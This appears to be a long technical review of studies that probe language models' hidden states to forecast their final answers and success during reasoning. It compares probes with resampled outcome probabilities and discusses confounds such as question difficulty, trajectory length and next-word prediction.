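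Checks of this kind helped when Zhou and colleagues inserted misleading sentences. The model's later reasoning undid most of the damage, though it rarely changed a correct answer in ordinary runs. Text with no visible effect on one trajectory can therefore make the model's answers more reliable overall. Scalena and colleagues acknowledge that their method has a related limit. It shows what the model would answer if forced, and the added text may make the model settle on an answer it would otherwise have kept considering.

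*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) uses a looser definition, under which every step after the first correct forced answer is performative. On a four-option question, a model that guessed independently at random at five cuts would hit the correct letter at least once 76% of the time, and all its later reasoning would then count as performative. The paper distinguishes this kind of faithfulness, which concerns timing, from whether the written steps cause the answer, and its labels measure only the timing.

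Resampling would test more directly whether the remaining text matters, but neither Boppana and colleagues nor Scalena and colleagues generated fresh continuations from their prefixes. Suppose a calibrated probe gives answer B a probability of 95% at each of many prefixes. Every prefix might have a 5% chance of ending in a different answer, in which case later text can still change any of the outcomes. Or 19 in 20 prefixes might be certain to end in B and the rest certain to end in a different answer, in which case the outcomes are already settled and the probe has missed the ones that aren't B. Sampling a hundred continuations from each prefix would distinguish these cases.

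At a commitment boundary, it is useful to compare the prefixes just before and just after the sentence. If the forced probability of the final answer jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 and the outcome probability jumps with it, the sentence is a forking point. If the outcome probability was already 0.9 before the sentence, the model was already likely to reach this answer, and the sentence only supplied a step the model needed to give it when forced to answer immediately. Scalena and colleagues found that different trajectories for the same problem tend to pass through the same temporary guesses, which suggests that some boundaries are predictable in this way.

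The nearest existing data come from Zhou and colleagues, who took the first cut at which the 1.5-billion-parameter model's forced answer was correct, whatever happened later, and generated four continuations from each. Across 379 such prefixes, continuing lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. All four continuations kept the correct answer at 348 prefixes, and at least two lost it at 13. Four continuations give little information about any single prefix, but losses were more common where the original trajectory had also ended in a wrong answer. At those 12 prefixes, only 48% of new continuations kept the correct answer, compared with 98% at the others.

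## What a probe may be reading instead of a decision

A probe that predicts an outcome early may be reading something other than a decision. It may detect that the model is about to name an answer it is only considering, or that the question is one the model nearly always gets right. At late positions, it may detect that the question is hard, which may be the only reason the trajectory is still running. Researchers can test these explanations separately, and in several cases most of the apparent signal disappeared when they did.

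### The next word

*When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* tests whether an answer probe only detects the name the model is about to write. It trains two probes at the same token, one to predict which candidate the model will name next and the other to predict the model's final answer.

Most of the experiments use DecisionDepth, a set of synthetic puzzles. Each candidate appears once in the puzzle, in the same role and at a random position, so no surface feature reveals the answer. Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.1-8B worked through the puzzles in ordinary text, without a special reasoning mode. The study used trajectories that ended correctly but named a wrong candidate before the right one. From each, it took the token just before the first mention of a wrong candidate, so the next candidate mentioned always differed from the final answer.

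Both probes give candidate k the score

s_k = (Ux)·(Va_k)

Here x is the hidden state, a_k is the model's representation of the candidate's name, and U and V are learned matrices that reduce x and a_k to four numbers each. With K candidates, a random guess at the final answer is correct 1/K of the time. The next mention is always a wrong candidate, so a probe that had only learned to rule out the correct candidate would score 1/(K − 1). The study uses this higher figure as the chance level for the next mention.

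| Model and task | Next mention (chance) | Final answer (chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 0.966 (0.234) | 0.221 (0.186) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 0.867 (0.244) | 0.240 (0.192) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, logical deduction | 0.705 (0.211) | 0.166 (0.173) |

The logical deduction puzzles come from BIG-Bench Hard, a public set of difficult tasks. Only 61 trajectories on these puzzles met the rule about unnamed answers, so their row also includes points after the model had named the right answer.

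The final answer did become readable when the model was about to write it. On DecisionDepth, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B's final-answer probe was 0.182 sixteen tokens before the conclusion first named the answer, 0.393 four tokens before, 0.857 one token before and 0.389 two tokens after. Mendi and Bent found a similar pattern for the decision to speak or stay silent. Their probe scored 0.64 to 0.68 at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, about the same as the text baseline, and was nearly perfect at the end. They conclude that the decision forms late, but the score would also jump at the end if the probe were reading the words the model was about to write.

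DecisionDepth also shows how much the results of probing and resampling can differ. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the puzzles, so its average outcome probability for the right answer was already about 0.99 at the prompt. A probe at the prompt scored 0.178, no better than chance, probably because the model reliably works out the answer but does so only in the text it writes after the prompt.

The study then tested the effect of changing the next-word information. In Qwen3.5-4B, it replaced the layer-20 hidden state just before a mention of one candidate with the state from just before a mention of another candidate in the same trajectory. The model then named the second candidate in 70% of 397 cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without any replacement.

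The study acknowledges that the 70% is close to what one would expect, because the later layers use this state to write the name. The 0.5% is more interesting because it means the model could name a different candidate and still give its usual answer. But the replacement affected one token at one layer and left the earlier hidden states intact, so the model still had everything it needed to recover. A separate attempt to steer the final answer changed none of 400 answers, so the study has no working intervention on the answer for comparison.

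### Where the final answer is easier to read

The same study found the opposite order in Qwen3-8B when the model answered four-option MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on. The study used an attention probe over the whole prefix, as Boppana and colleagues did. It defined the next mention as the first option letter the model referred to in the following 64 tokens, and tested every position where this letter differed from the final answer.

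The baseline was to always guess the most common letter. Over 467 questions, the final-answer probe beat this baseline by 63 percentage points at layer 22, and the next-mention probe beat its own baseline by 23. The final-answer probe was still 40 points above its baseline at positions before the model had referred to any option, so it wasn't just reading a letter from the text. Repeating the most recently mentioned letter would have gained only 17.5 points.

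The final answer stays the same throughout a trajectory, so a probe can get every position right by recognising one thing about the question. The next mention keeps changing, so even a predictor that always gave the best single letter for each question would be right only 57.7% of the time. The gap between 63 and 23 therefore doesn't measure how much information the model stores about each target.

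The change of model probably did not reverse the order. In an exploratory follow-up, Qwen3.5-4B's final answer was also easier to read than its next mention on MMLU, although DecisionDepth had found the opposite for the same model. The two experiments differed in task, positions, type of probe and reasoning mode. The study also found that a small probe at the last prompt token on MMLU identified the eventual answer only 26.6% of the time, against 25% by chance. This complicates what would have been my best guess about the reversal, that the model has an answer early because many MMLU questions test recall.

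### Easy questions and hard questions

Many probes predict whether the model will succeed, and these can score well by recognising difficult questions. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores each run with its task's failure rate, using no information from the run itself, has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. Within either task its AUROC is 0.5, because every run gets the same score.

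The AUROC over all runs is a weighted average of two parts:

AUROC(all) = w × AUROC(within tasks) + (1 − w) × AUROC(between tasks)

The weight w is the share of success-failure pairs in which both runs come from the same task. It is very small in practice. With 500 tasks and ten runs each, only nine of the other 4,999 runs share a given run's task, and many tasks have only successes or only failures. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, w never exceeded 0.07%. On 80,036 runs by three Llama models, a predictor using only each model's failure rate on each task reached 0.945 overall and 0.5 within tasks.

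They also trained linear probes on the hidden states of two open models that had each attempted 500 coding tasks ten times. They read the states after the agent's first, third, fifth and tenth turns. The average AUROC within tasks was 0.509 for one model and 0.513 for the other. The hidden states did identify the code repository almost perfectly, which would help a probe recognise hard tasks. For the second model, the data ruled out an AUROC of about 0.554 or more, but not a weaker signal such as 0.53.

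A probe may score low within tasks because the runs have not yet diverged, rather than because it missed something. In that case, even an ideal probe would score close to 0.5. The study did not resample from the same prefixes, which would have shown whether the runs had diverged. On a fixed set of runs by the Llama models, the within-task AUROC of the study's predictors based on visible behaviour rose from 0.509 after one turn to 0.598 after ten.

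The same problem affects reasoning without tools. Bulut scored 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 using only whether the model's other attempts at the same problem had succeeded, and got an AUROC of 0.873. According to *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026), signals of correctness that hold across questions weaken substantially within one question.

### A signal that survives within one question

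Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, found a clearer signal between runs of the same question. The model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and is looped, meaning it passes each token through the same layers four times. It answered logic questions with "True", "False" or "Unknown". A probe read the hidden states up to the 48th token of each answer, and Kirin excluded answers that had stated a conclusion by then.

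Across questions, the probe predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to the tokens it wrote. But the number of reasoning steps needed and the prompt length together gave 0.686 without the probe. On a second set of 1,164 harder questions, Kirin added six such facts about the question to the token probabilities. This baseline reached 0.681, and the hidden states reached 0.683. Combining the two gave 0.734, which is 0.053 above the baseline (95% interval −0.006 to 0.109).

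In 73 held-out pairs of one correct and one wrong answer to the same question, the probe scored the correct answer higher 74% of the time (interval 64% to 83%). Question difficulty cannot explain this, because it is the same for both answers in a pair.

Timing explains much of the probe's accuracy. Kirin scored all 237 pairs, and in 185 of them the wrong answer reached its conclusion sooner. The probe was right in 76% of those 185 pairs and in 52% of the other 52. It may therefore be detecting that the model is reaching a conclusion quickly, which is real information about the particular run but is different from information about which answer the model has chosen. A simple classifier that used word and character frequencies in the same text did about as well as the probe, getting 75% of the 73 pairs right.

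The result has not yet carried over to other settings. The probe correctly ranked 53% of 253 pairs on school mathematics problems and 57% of 102 pairs on a related version of the model, and both figures are compatible with chance.

### The right answer instead of the model's answer

A probe that predicts a model's final answer can also succeed by detecting the *correct* answer. If the model is right about 88% of the time, as Ouro-RLTT was on the first set of logic questions, the labels for its answers mostly match the labels for the correct ones.

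Kirin trained a probe on that set to predict which option the model would give, but the probe mostly learned to solve the questions. On 155 wrong answers, it picked the correct option 70% of the time and the model's option 17% of the time. When two answers to the same question ended in different options, the probe matched each answer's own option 54% of the time, which was indistinguishable from chance.

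Hidden states can contain information that could lead to the right answer even when the model doesn't use it. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied single hidden states from step-by-step reasoning into a run where the model had to answer immediately. Some states from reasoning that ended in a wrong answer still led the model to the right answer in the second run.

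Other probes do follow the model's own answer, even when it is wrong. On 102 MMLU questions that Qwen3-8B got wrong, the final-answer probe in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct one 11.5% of the time. Cox and colleagues' probes also tracked mistaken answers on the anachronism task. These probes therefore don't only find the correct answer, but some wrong answers may still be predictable from the question, because different models often make the same mistakes.

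### Long trajectories and short ones

*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) reported one of the strongest early forecasts of success. Qwen3-8B generated one greedy solution to each of 1,500 mathematics problems, half easy and half hard. A linear probe on the hidden states of the first four reasoning tokens predicted, with an AUROC of 0.84, whether the solution would be correct. David concluded that the model's assessment of its own success emerges after only a few tokens.

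The choice of problems could produce much of this score. The model solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones, so a rule based only on which half a problem came from would have an AUROC of 0.77. The probe scored 0.77 among the easy problems and 0.72 among the hard ones, but difficulty also varies within each half. With only one solution per problem, w is zero and we can't compare solutions to the same problem.

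Bulut made that comparison with a public dataset of 256 solutions to each of 128 problems, written by a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. A closely matched probe reached 0.849 across problems after four tokens. Within the 22 problems that had enough successes and failures, it scored 0.496. Separate probes for each problem later showed a clear early signal in three of the 22. Those three problems accounted for 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of them, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, apparently because the model had answered without reasoning.

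Another problem is that short trajectories drop out at later positions. In David's data, 1,500 trajectories reached the fourth token and only 566 reached the 512th. Hard problems take longer, so they make up more of the sample at late positions. Suppose that 80% of the easy trajectories and 20% of the hard ones have finished by some point, and that the success rates within each half stay the same. The score of the rule that uses only "easy" or "hard" then falls from 0.77 to 0.67, although the rule has the same information as before. David attributes the late decline in the probe's score to this kind of selection. The early score did not depend on this selection, since it stayed above 0.84 when David counted only long trajectories.

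Selection doesn't explain every decline. Bulut kept the same solutions in the sample up to token 128, and the AUROC across problems still fell from 0.849 at the fourth token to 0.586 at the sixteenth. Bulut attributes the drop to information about the prompt fading from the most recent hidden states as the model writes.

The limit on a solution's length can also determine whether it counts as correct. David stopped every solution at 512 tokens, so the 566 trajectories at the last position had all reached that limit. Many of them probably failed because they ran out of tokens, in which case the probe was partly predicting which solutions would be short. Kirin encountered this problem when testing Ouro-RLTT on school mathematics problems. With a limit of 224 tokens, 61% of the model's answers counted as correct. With 448 tokens, 94% of the answers that the software could read were correct.

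Length is a strong predictor on its own. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a baseline from the number of tokens and turns so far. Across tasks, it beat the best hidden-state probe at all four points they tested on one model, but within tasks the baseline scored 0.50. They also measured how much information about final length leaks when researchers cut each run at a fraction of that length. One published failure predictor scored 0.630 a quarter of the way through each run, but 0.566 at a fixed turn with about the same amount of work visible. The final length alone scored 0.614. For similar reasons, Subhnil and colleagues compare their probes with a rule based only on length.

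### Probes that fail to learn

A probe's score can also be too low, because the probe may miss information that is present in the activations.

In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, a small probe read Qwen3.5-4B's next mention on DecisionDepth with an accuracy of 0.966. The study later tried to read the next mention on the same puzzles with the attention probe it had used on MMLU. Only two of twelve probes improved on their training data, and the study reported no accuracies for them. The later experiment also had the model's reasoning mode on and used many more positions. Still, its result does not justify concluding that the model's hidden states lack the word it is about to write.

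When a probe trains successfully but detects no signal, researchers can add a known signal to test whether the probe would have detected one. On DecisionDepth, the study added the representation of the right answer to each hidden state, at full strength or scaled down, and retrained the probe.

| Strength of the planted signal | Accuracy for the final answer, Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|
| Full | 0.975 |
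| One tenth | 0.317 |
| About one thirtieth | 0.249 |
| Nothing planted | 0.221 |

If the model stored its final answer in this form, the signal must have been weaker than about a thirtieth of full strength. The model could also store the answer in a different form, which this test would not detect. On the logical deduction puzzles, the probe missed a signal planted at one tenth strength, so its failure to find the final answer there is weaker evidence that the answer was absent.

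The study ran the same check before obtaining its result at the MMLU prompt. It discarded a first attempt, which used the wording of the options, because the probe could not reliably find the planted answers. It then gave each option position a fixed code. The new probe found the planted option every time at full strength and 88% of the time at one tenth strength, but scored only 26.6% on the unaltered states. A simple, strong code for the option's position is therefore unlikely at that token and layer. Boppana and colleagues used larger models and probes that read the whole prefix, so their early forecasts can still be right.

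A larger probe does not always help. The study trained four probes of increasing size on DecisionDepth hidden states from before the reasoning. Accuracy on the training data rose from 0.300 to 0.959 because the larger probes memorised their examples, but accuracy on new puzzles stayed between 0.157 and 0.193.

### Which results have passed the controls

| Explanation | Control | Passed | Failed |
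|---|---|---|---|
| The next word | Train a second probe at the same tokens to predict the next candidate named | Qwen3-8B on MMLU | DecisionDepth; logical deduction |
| Difficulty or type of request | Compare runs of the same question, or use a text baseline that reads the prompt | Kirin, on one logic task; Afzal and colleagues, by a small margin | David, in Bulut's reconstruction; the coding-agent probes; Mendi and Bent, at the prompt |
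| The correct answer | Score the probe on questions the model gets wrong | Cox and colleagues, on anachronisms; Qwen3-8B on MMLU | Kirin's option probe |
| Length and selection | Keep the same trajectories at every position, count position in tokens and compare with length alone | David's early score, for selection only | The coding-agent probes, against length |
| A weak probe | Check that the probe trains and can find a planted signal | The low scores on DecisionDepth and at the MMLU prompt | Logical deduction; the attention probes on DecisionDepth |

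Some of these controls do not apply before the reasoning starts, which is where Cox et al. and Esakkiraja et al. obtained their high scores. At that point, the next word only begins the reasoning, and all runs of a prompt share the same hidden state. The main remaining control is the text baseline, which neither group ran.

A text baseline also needs enough text to be useful. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that a probe at the first token predicted whether two reasoning models would refuse a request, with AUROCs of 0.949 and 0.897. Its text baseline scored 0.500 and 0.515, but the only input to that baseline was the first token the model wrote, which may well be the same word for almost every request. A classifier given the request itself would be a much harder baseline for the probe to beat.

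Among the answer forecasts, the one for Qwen3-8B on MMLU has the strongest evidence. The probe beat the next-mention control, worked before the model had referred to any option, and predicted the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. The study did not test whether another model could predict the same answers from the question alone, or whether the probe can distinguish two runs of the same question that end in different answers.

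## Experiments that compare probes with resampled outcomes

Most studies of early forecasts score a probe against each trajectory's actual outcome. A few instead compare it with outcome probabilities estimated by resampling. This lets researchers check whether the probe's values are accurate and change at the right points in the trajectory.

### Predicting the outcome curve from single tokens

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?* They ran Forking Paths Analysis on Llama-3.2 3B's responses to ten multiple-choice algebra questions to estimate, by resampling, the distribution over answers at every token. They then trained linear probes to predict each distribution from the hidden state at that token.

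They measured the error with the KL divergence. For a resampled distribution o and a forecast g, this is

KL = Σ o(A) × log(o(A)/g(A)), summed over the answers A

The loss is zero when the probe's distribution over answers matches the resampled one. When resampling always gives the same answer, a loss of 0.11 means the probe gave that answer a 90% probability, and a loss of 0.19 means 83%.

| Forecast | KL loss |
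|---|---|
| Probe on Llama's hidden states | 0.11 |
| Probe on the hidden states of Gemma-2 2B reading the same text | 0.19 |
| All probability on the most common answer | 0.85 |
| Equal probability for every answer | 1.53 |

The 0.11 is weak evidence that the probe generalizes, because the training and test tokens come from the same responses. Outcome curves are mostly flat between forks, so a test token usually has neighbours in the training set with almost the same distribution. A probe could score well by learning which part of a response a token belongs to, which would be useless on a new question.

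The curves also seem to have put nearly all the probability on one answer at most tokens. The questions have five options, and if these were the only outcomes, a uniform forecast would have a loss of log 5, or 1.61, where one answer is certain, and a lower loss where the answer is open. A loss of 1.53 is close to that maximum. The average therefore mostly reflects tokens where the outcome was nearly settled, and Zur and colleagues give no separate score for tokens near a fork.

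The second model, Gemma, is a control for the text. It reads the same words but does not write the continuation, so its hidden states should contain information from the text but none about Llama's own tendencies. Both probes can exploit neighbouring tokens, so the difference between 0.11 and 0.19 is more informative than either number alone. Zur and colleagues take this difference as a sign that Llama's states contain information about its future answers beyond what is in the text.

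This depends on their assumption that both models represent the text equally well. Gemma is the smaller model, and its states may summarize an algebra solution less well. Forecasting Gemma's answers from both models' states would help test this. If each model's own states gave the better forecast of its answers, a difference in how well the models represent the text could not explain both results. With only ten questions, it would also help to know how much the gap varies between them.

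### Steering before and after a fork

Zur and colleagues also tested whether a model is easier to steer while its final answer is still uncertain. They used four questions on which the most common answer came up in only four to six of ten runs. Their steering vector was the difference between the average hidden states of 500 responses that ended in a target answer and those of 500 that did not. They added this vector at a given token and at every token generated afterwards, and sampled ten continuations. They measured steering success as the share of continuations that ended in the target answer, minus that answer's probability without steering.

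One question asked for the percentage profit or loss on a book. The correct answer was a 3% profit, but at token 114 the model wrote "loss", and the outcome shifted to a 3% loss. Steering towards the profit worked fairly well before that token and hardly at all after it. Across positions, steering success correlated at 0.57 with the unsteered probability of the target answer, with both on logarithmic scales. The average correlation over the four questions was 0.64.

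Zur, Bigelow and colleagues suggest in a poster on the study that steering might therefore reveal when a model makes its decision. But the same pattern would appear if the vector multiplied the odds of the target answer by the same factor at every point. If that factor were seven, a probability of 0.5 would rise to 0.875, a gain of 37.5 points, while a probability of 0.01 would rise by less than six points. Low steering success after a fork may mean only that the target answer is already unlikely, which resampling can measure without steering.

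The vector came from near the end of the responses, where it best separated the two groups. Zur and colleagues note that the answer has probably appeared in the text by then. The vector may therefore represent a stated answer instead of an early leaning towards one.

### Forecasting reruns of the same prompt

Testing on new questions avoids the problem of neighbouring tokens. In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026) ran reasoning models ten times on each prompt. They trained a forecaster to read one complete trajectory and predict how often the other runs gave the same answer. This frequency estimates the outcome probability, at the prompt, for the trajectory's answer. The prediction isn't an early forecast because it uses the whole trajectory, but the experiment does show whether resampled probabilities can be learned.

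The forecaster is a copy of the target model with an extra network that pools the hidden states of all tokens into one number. All its weights were trained on questions about factual claims, logic and arithmetic. For Qwen3.5-2B, its forecasts had a rank correlation of 0.740 with the resampled rates. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same trajectories without training on this task, reached 0.224 and 0.267.

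They also tried several variants on a second model, OLMo-3-7B-Think. One froze the copied model and trained only the pooling network, which makes it an attention probe on the target's own hidden states.

| Variant | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Copy of the target model, all weights trained | 0.568 |
| Frozen copy, only the pooling network trained | 0.475 |
| Same design with random starting weights, all weights trained | 0.477 |
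| Copy of the target model, all weights trained, prompt only | 0.348 |

The third row is a text baseline, because that network starts with no information about the target model and learns only from the written trajectories. It matched the probe on the target's hidden states, although the probe was slightly ahead on ordinary correlation (0.552 against 0.504). The hidden states are a good starting point for further training, but this result gives little reason to think they contain much information about the rerun rate that a network trained on the text could not learn.

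The untrained readers, GPT-5.4 and Claude, are a weaker comparison because they had no opportunity to learn which datasets have more stable answers, as a forecaster trained on those datasets can. When Levy and colleagues tested the OLMo forecaster on a dataset left out of its training, the correlation was only 0.242, 0.118 or 0.005, depending on the dataset. Further training on the left-out dataset raised these correlations to between 0.193 and 0.539.

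### Forecasting success rates

The pre-reasoning probes of Lugoloobi and colleagues were also tested on new questions. On school competition problems, the rank correlation between the probes' forecasts and success rates resampled over 50 attempts per question was 0.64 for two Qwen2.5-Math models. A text baseline using word frequencies reached 0.47. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's correlation fell from 0.58 at the lowest reasoning effort to 0.40 at the highest, and the text baseline's fell from 0.42 to 0.25. Some of this decline may come from the labels, which used only five attempts per question, so more questions tie at five out of five as the model improves.

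In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) paused a model partway through solving a mathematics problem and had it write a question about its last step for a "teacher", usually the same model, to answer. Before the teacher replied, a small neural network probe used the hidden states from before and after the question to forecast the share of continuations that would end correctly. The main text gives Brier scores from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B, and Luo and colleagues describe the probe as reasonably calibrated.

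An appendix gives weaker figures for what seems to be the same test. The Brier scores are 0.197 for the smallest Qwen3 model, 0.209 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.195 for the largest. The rank correlations with the success rate are between 0.21 and 0.36.

Even the better scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. If a model succeeds 90% of the time, a constant forecast of 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.09, which is better than 0.121. Without its thinking mode, Qwen3-14B solved 96% of the easier test problems and 88.5% of the harder ones. The probe may have been tested on more difficult points than average, but the scores alone don't show that it did better than a constant forecast.

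Luo and colleagues also report that the probe explained 55% to 80% of the variance on validation data. They compare its squared error with the variance of single right-or-wrong outcomes, but the probe predicts success rates, which vary less. If every problem had a success rate of 0.5, a constant forecast of 0.5 would score 100% on this measure.

### Three kinds of wrong answer

The largest comparison is by Subhnil and colleagues. They had Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B attempt 35,854 hard mathematics problems, usually four times each. They divided each trajectory into steps of at least 400 tokens. For every trajectory that ended in a wrong answer, they sampled eight continuations from about every second step, and 16 from some steps.

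They then classified the incorrect trajectories by their best reachable value, which is the highest chance of success from the current step onwards. They called a trajectory unrecoverable from the first step at which this value was 10% or less. The table gives the results for the 8B model.

| Failure type | Definition | Share of wrong trajectories | Missed by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | Unrecoverable from the prompt onwards | 53% | 80% |
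| PIT | Becomes unrecoverable partway through | 38% | 81% |
| Near miss | Still recoverable at the last step measured | 9% | 47% |

For example, a model might find a valid approach, make a sign error and then build on the error. The step with the sign error is the PIT step, where the model loses the ability to recover.

The table shows results for the probe with an AUROC of 0.81 for final correctness. The probe misses a wrong trajectory if, at the last step, it puts the probability of a correct answer at 50% or more. The miss rates overstate how poor the forecasts are, because about 83% of the 8B model's trajectories ended correctly. A forecast of 0.83 for every trajectory would be calibrated and would still miss every failure.

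At the last step measured, failures classed as near misses still have more than a 10% chance of success, while those classed as PITs have 10% or less. A probe that tracked the outcome probability would therefore score near misses higher, but the PIT got the higher score in 76% of pairs for the 8B model and 67% for the 4B model. This may be because a trajectory that has settled on a wrong answer resembles one that has settled on the right answer, while a near miss still contains signs of doubt.

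Subhnil and colleagues trained a second probe on the same hidden states, but labeled wrong trajectories with their resampled success rates instead of the final result. This probe reversed the ranking, giving the PIT the higher score in only 40% of pairs for the 8B model and 36% for the 4B model. It was slightly worse at predicting final correctness, with an AUROC about 0.025 lower. The two probes also differed in attention pattern, step weights and training length, so the labels may not be the only cause. Still, the result shows that a probe's error on some group of trajectories doesn't necessarily mean that the hidden states lack the information.

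A third probe was trained only on the resampled rates of wrong trajectories that were recoverable at the start. At the last step measured, it separated near misses from PITs with an AUROC of 0.91. Its predictions at individual steps were poor. For the 4B model, their average absolute error was 0.123, higher than the 0.104 that always predicting zero would have given.

That comparison makes the probe look worse than it should. The average absolute error from always forecasting zero equals the average success rate, so most of the rates must have been low. Suppose three quarters of the steps have a rate of 0 and the rest have 0.4. Forecasting zero gives an average absolute error of 0.10, while forecasting the true average, 0.1, gives 0.15. But cross-entropy training pushes the probe toward the average, which has a lower mean squared error than zero (0.03 against 0.04). The probe's values may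 still be bad, but its absolute error doesn't show that they are worse than no forecast.

The failure types also depend on the resampling procedure. The original trajectories could run to about 16,000 tokens, but each continuation stopped at 4,096, so, as in Bulut's experiments, the model might be able to solve some problems classed as capability gaps if it had a longer continuation.

### Locating the step where recovery is lost

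Subhnil and colleagues compared their probes with a rule that uses only the number of steps, L. It predicts that recovery is lost at step

t = round(f × (L − 1))

They chose the fraction f on other problems. The median PIT step comes 70% of the way through the 4B model's trajectories and 75% of the way through the 8B model's, so the rule picks a late step. A prediction counts as correct if it is within two steps of the PIT step.

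| Probe | Probe correct | Length rule correct |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to point to the PIT step, 4B | 46.3% | 46.9% |
| Average of five such probes, 4B | 49.5% | 46.9% |
| Trained on resampled rates, 4B | 36.4% | 48.1% |
| Trained on resampled rates, 8B | 42.9% | 50.3% |

No single probe beat the rule, even though the probes in the first two rows had access to the complete trajectory. The average of five probes did slightly better than the rule (95% interval for the difference: 0.2 to 5.0 points), but when the probes were trained with a different weighting, the advantage could have been due to chance.

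The first probe did learn something besides length. On about a third of the trajectories, either the probe or the rule was correct but not both, and each was right about equally often. At least one was correct on just under two thirds of all trajectories, so a method that could pick the correct one whenever they differed would do much better than either alone.

A search over stored resampling estimates tested every second step and then narrowed down the interval. It found the PIT step within two steps in 80.4% of cases, using an average of 6.6 prefixes per trajectory, or roughly 26 to 53 continuations at the dataset's four to eight per prefix. Because the same stored estimates define the PIT step, this result shows how few prefixes a search needs to reproduce the full scan. Subhnil and colleagues warn against comparing the search's score with the probes'.

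They add two caveats about the probes' scores. Because they handled padding incorrectly, they read hidden states up to 512 tokens too early. For about half of the trajectories, the state meant for the last step came from an earlier step. They did not repeat the experiments with corrected positions. They consider noisy labels the bigger problem. When they checked the labels against larger samples, labels from eight continuations agreed 64% of the time, and labels from 16 agreed 75% of the time.

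The PIT step is especially sensitive to noise because of how it is defined. One success in eight continuations is enough for a step to count as recoverable. If the true chance of success stays at 5% throughout the second half of a trajectory, eight continuations will include at least one success 34% of the time, and the last step where this happens determines the PIT step. The extra continuations at some steps reduce this problem but don't remove it, and no probe could predict these chance successes.

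### Looking for the largest changes

The outcome probability may also change only a little at a PIT step, for example from 15% to 8%, because the best reachable value just before the step is usually low already. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) instead looked for the places where the probability changes most, to improve training by generating alternative continuations where they are most likely to end differently.

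The study used four models with one trajectory for each AIME or GPQA-Diamond problem. It estimated the chance of success from 16 continuations at each of up to 128 line breaks per trajectory. Each method selected ten of these positions. The study connected the estimates at the selected positions with straight lines and added up the gaps between these lines and the curve through all the estimates. A method scored well if its positions bracketed the large changes.

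Three of the methods test for a change in the model's apparent answer. One compares forced answers at consecutive line breaks. Another measures how strongly each layer favours the trajectory's final answer, so it requires that answer as an input. The third requires neither the final answer nor resampled labels. It uses a direction in the hidden states, fitted to examples in which another model wrote continuations with rising, steady or falling confidence.

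One of these methods came first in all eight combinations of model and problem set. The activation direction alone beat every baseline in seven of them. The baselines included even spacing, next-token uncertainty and GPT-5.5 reading the text. In one AIME trajectory, the ten positions chosen from forced answers captured 3.6 times as much change as the ten chosen by next-token uncertainty, six of which fell in a stretch where the model always succeeded.

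The average margins were small, however. On GPQA-Diamond, the activation direction had an error of 5.94, compared with 6.04 for the best baseline, a difference of less than 2%. Sampling noise may hide part of the advantage. An estimate from 16 continuations has a standard error of 0.125 when the true probability is 0.5, so many of the apparent changes were random variation that no method could have predicted.

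### Are probes better at levels than at jumps?

These results suggest that probes can estimate how high an outcome curve is but not where it jumps. This interpretation is tentative because the studies also differ in many other ways.

| Study | Target | Labels for training | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zur and colleagues | Answer distribution at each token | Resampled distributions | Other tokens of the same responses |
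| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Success rate at the prompt | Resampled rates | New questions |
| Levy and colleagues | Rate at which reruns repeat an answer | Resampled rates | New questions |
| Luo and colleagues | Success rate partway through | Resampled rates | New questions |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Step where recovery is lost | Final results, resampled rates or the step itself | New questions |
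| *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* | Positions of large changes | None, or written examples of changing confidence | New questions |

The good results on levels come mainly from comparisons between questions. Lugoloobi and colleagues and Levy and colleagues forecast probabilities at the prompt, where recognising difficult or ambiguous questions helps. Locating a step means comparing positions within one trajectory, so the question stays the same. Within a single task, the coding-agent probes of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues scored close to chance. Results on levels and jumps may therefore differ largely because one involves comparing questions and the other comparing positions.

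Zur and colleagues measured levels within a trajectory, but they tested on tokens next to the training tokens. Their average error would also hide mistakes at forks. Suppose a curve of 200 tokens falls from 0.90 to 0.05 at a single token, and an otherwise perfect probe predicts the drop ten tokens late. The probe is off by 0.85 on those ten tokens, but its average error over the whole curve is only about 0.04.

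A probe can also get every jump in the outcome probability right while getting the level wrong, for example if its estimate is always 20 points too high. The forced answers in *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* may behave somewhat like this. They can differ greatly from the outcome probability and still change at the same places.

An older comparison comes from reinforcement learning, where PPO, a common training algorithm, uses a value network to forecast the final reward from each prefix. *VinePPO* (2024) checked these forecasts against the average reward of 256 continuations at each reasoning step. The share of forecasts within 0.05 of that average started low and reached only 65% during training. The network also often rated hopeless prefixes as promising and vice versa, so even the levels of its forecasts were poor.

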